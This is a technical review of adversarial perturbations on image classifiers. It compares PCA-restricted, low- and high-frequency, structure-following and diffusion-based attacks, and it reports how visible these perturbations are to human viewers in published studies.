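PCA records only the mean and covariance of the images, and very different images can agree on both. For example, reflecting an image through the mean gives

x′ = 2μ − x

This reverses the sign of every coefficient but leaves its size unchanged, so x′ and x have the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean. x′ looks roughly like a photographic negative, with dark skies and pale shadows.

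The cloudy random patterns from the first section can also have the same covariance as photographs. A sharp edge requires coarse and fine waves to line up at the same place. In photographs, the coefficients of these waves are uncorrelated but not independent, and the covariance matrix contains no information about how the waves line up.

A perturbation made from leading components tends to look like a faint cloud over the photograph, and on a plain wall it may look like a stain. Each component is a pattern found in real images, but their sum may not follow the outline of any object in the photograph.

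The black-box attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) deliberately uses such patterns. It draws its trial perturbations from Perlin noise, a method for generating smooth textures in computer graphics. The paper describes the noise as having "a reasonably 'natural' look", which fits the texture itself better than a photograph with the texture added.

### Why some changes are easier to see

People detect faint stripes most easily at a few cycles per degree of visual angle, where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark stripe. They are less sensitive to much finer stripes and to very gradual shading.

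Suppose an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 6 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away, and so covers about 5.7 degrees of the visual field. The finest stripes it can show have about 20 cycles per degree, which makes them hard to see. Guo and colleagues used a subspace of 2,352 cosine waves, with stripes of up to about 2.4 cycles per degree, close to the most visible range. One slow change from light to dark and back across the whole image has less than 0.2 cycles per degree. The first few components may therefore be harder to see than slightly later ones of the same strength.

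Enlarging the image to a width of 34 cm brings its finest stripes down to about 3.5 cycles per degree, where they are much easier to see. The perturbation's norm and principal components stay the same, so determining its visibility also requires knowing the viewing conditions.

Texture in the photograph also hides changes, an effect called masking. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a picture in which a perturbation is harder to see among dense bubbles than on a smooth background. A principal component of a dataset has the same pattern whichever photograph an attacker adds it to. The first few hundred components are also too smooth to confine a change to a small textured area, so part of the perturbation usually falls on smooth areas such as sky, skin or walls, where it is easier to see.

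### Low-frequency perturbations

Guo and colleagues also repeated their Carlini–Wagner test with fewer than 2,352 cosine waves. The table converts their mean squared changes into a typical change per pixel value.

| Dimensions | Typical change, in steps out of 255 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (no restriction) | 1.3 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 588 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

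Guo and colleagues describe all these perturbations as imperceptible, although the patterns look smoother when shown on their own. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, perturbations restricted to the lowest 128 by 128 of 299 by 299 frequencies, or fewer, were visible, while unrestricted ones were not. The visible perturbations didn't change what the picture seemed to show.

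The two findings are compatible because the perturbations differ in size. Guo and colleagues' attack minimises the perturbation and changed a typical value by two or three steps, whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of about 16 steps. Both teams judged visibility from their own example images, without independent viewers.

Sharma and colleagues also found that smoothness helps only against some networks. Low-frequency perturbations were much better at fooling adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and the winning defence from a 2017 competition gave no extra protection against them. Against ordinary networks, restricting perturbations to low frequencies made white-box attacks less successful and did not help perturbations transfer from one network to another. An attacker who can compute an ordinary network's gradient therefore gets a more visible perturbation without a higher success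 rate.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies didn't help on small images either. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.9% without an attack, 54.6% under an attack using all frequencies, and 26.5% under one using only the lowest 4 by 4.

### High-frequency perturbations

Luo and colleagues instead kept the perturbation out of the low frequencies. Their attack changes an image so that a network's inner features resemble those of a very different image. A penalty discourages changes to a low-frequency version of the picture, computed with Haar wavelets by replacing each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. Brightening one pixel in a block and darkening another equally adds no penalty, but brightening both does.

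The next table shows their results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of a network's features for two sets of images, and lower values indicate that the sets are more alike. The last column measures how much the low-frequency version changed.

| Attack | Success | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 45.51 | 17.41 |
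| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| Feature attack, no penalty | 98.56% | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| Feature attack with penalty | 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The penalty almost eliminated low-frequency change, and Luo and colleagues show that the remaining perturbation is concentrated at edges and in complex textures. It lies mostly along trailing components, so it fails the first two tests of naturalness, but it has the best FID in the table.

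This is only moderate evidence that high frequencies are less visible. Most of the improvement over Carlini–Wagner came from the feature attack, and adding the penalty lowered the FID by only 0.73. Luo and colleagues also ran Carlini–Wagner with a high confidence setting, which makes its perturbations larger. FID is computed from a neural network's responses, so a perturbation that changes those responses can raise the score without being easier for people to see.

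### Following the shapes in an image

Other methods try to preserve edges and objects, which a fixed set of principal components cannot do. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used generative models, which are networks that turn a short list of numbers into an image. For handwritten characters, they trained one model per class. Their attack encodes an image as ten numbers, changes each by at most 0.3, and decodes the result. It might remove the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover in a set of clothing images.

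These changes affect whole strokes and garment parts, and the rest of the picture adjusts to match. A linear combination of components doesn't make this adjustment, so it can easily leave a half-transparent tail. But natural changes can alter the correct answer, for example by turning a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues guard against this by using a model trained only on the image's own class. Their method depends on the quality of the model, which limited their results on photographs of faces.

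They also report that ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles, but almost any random direction would too, as in Shamir and colleagues' experiments. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Matters*, preserve structure without a generative model. Their attack makes the same change to all pixels that have nearly the same value in a colour channel. With 255 ranges of values in each of three channels, it chooses at most 765 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The possible perturbations form a linear subspace, as with PCA, but its patterns come from the attacked image, so their outlines follow those in the image.

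A patch of sky with one exact colour stays uniform under this attack, whereas a principal component would usually shade it. Peng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 for PGD, and considered the two sets of images about equally natural, but they did not test this with independent viewers. Gradual shading is a weak point because similar colour values can move in opposite directions. If 120 falls by 20 and 121 rises by 20, the gap between them grows from 1 to 41, which could create a visible band.

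### Diffusion models

Recent attacks often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image through many small steps. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses this approach to hide where a photograph was taken, explains that an attacker can make small changes to the intermediate states. The remaining steps then turn those changes into image content.

Attacks from 2025 steer the process in different ways:

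- *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds the target classifier's gradient at each step and blends the result with a noisy copy of a reference image.
- *TRAIL* (2025) adjusts the diffusion model's weights for the image under attack, using one loss that rewards a wrong answer and another that penalises distance from the original pixels.
- *NatADiff* (2025) steers the image towards the boundary between two classes, which brings in visual cues from the wrong class.

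Unlike PCA, a diffusion model has learned how edges, textures and objects occur together, so it can add plausible details in plausible places. But these details can also change what the picture shows. Visual cues from another class may look natural but make the correct label doubtful.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The attack encodes a photograph, adjusts the code to fool a surrogate classifier, and decodes the result. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255, and the attack smooths the change to the code every ten steps. The perturbations are mostly low-frequency, so they are a useful comparison for leading components.

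### What people noticed

Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether images looked original. In the table, attack success is the average over nine networks for perturbations made on a ResNet-50. GI-FGSM and P2FA optimise pixels directly, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model.

| Images | Judged original | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% |
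| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% |

Latent Transfer Attack uses a model of natural images to make smooth changes, but people judged its results original no more often than those of GI-FGSM. It fooled far more networks, so its images might have looked better at a lower success rate. DiffAttack had a success rate similar to GI-FGSM's, and people judged its images original three times as often, though still much less often than unattacked ones. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack with "superior imperceptibility", which these ratings support only in comparison with other attacks.

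Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 346 participants and more than 34,000 ratings. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and all six failed their test of imperceptibility. They also tried GPT-4o as an automatic check, but it consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks.

None of these studies showed people both PCA-restricted and unrestricted perturbations that fool the same classifier equally often. The closest comparison is in the first two rows of Guo and colleagues' table, where both attacks always succeeded, but the restricted attack used cosine waves instead of principal components, and nobody rated the images. A direct test would use attacks that succeed equally often on the same photographs, keep the image size and viewing distance fixed, and show people each perturbed image both alone and beside the original.
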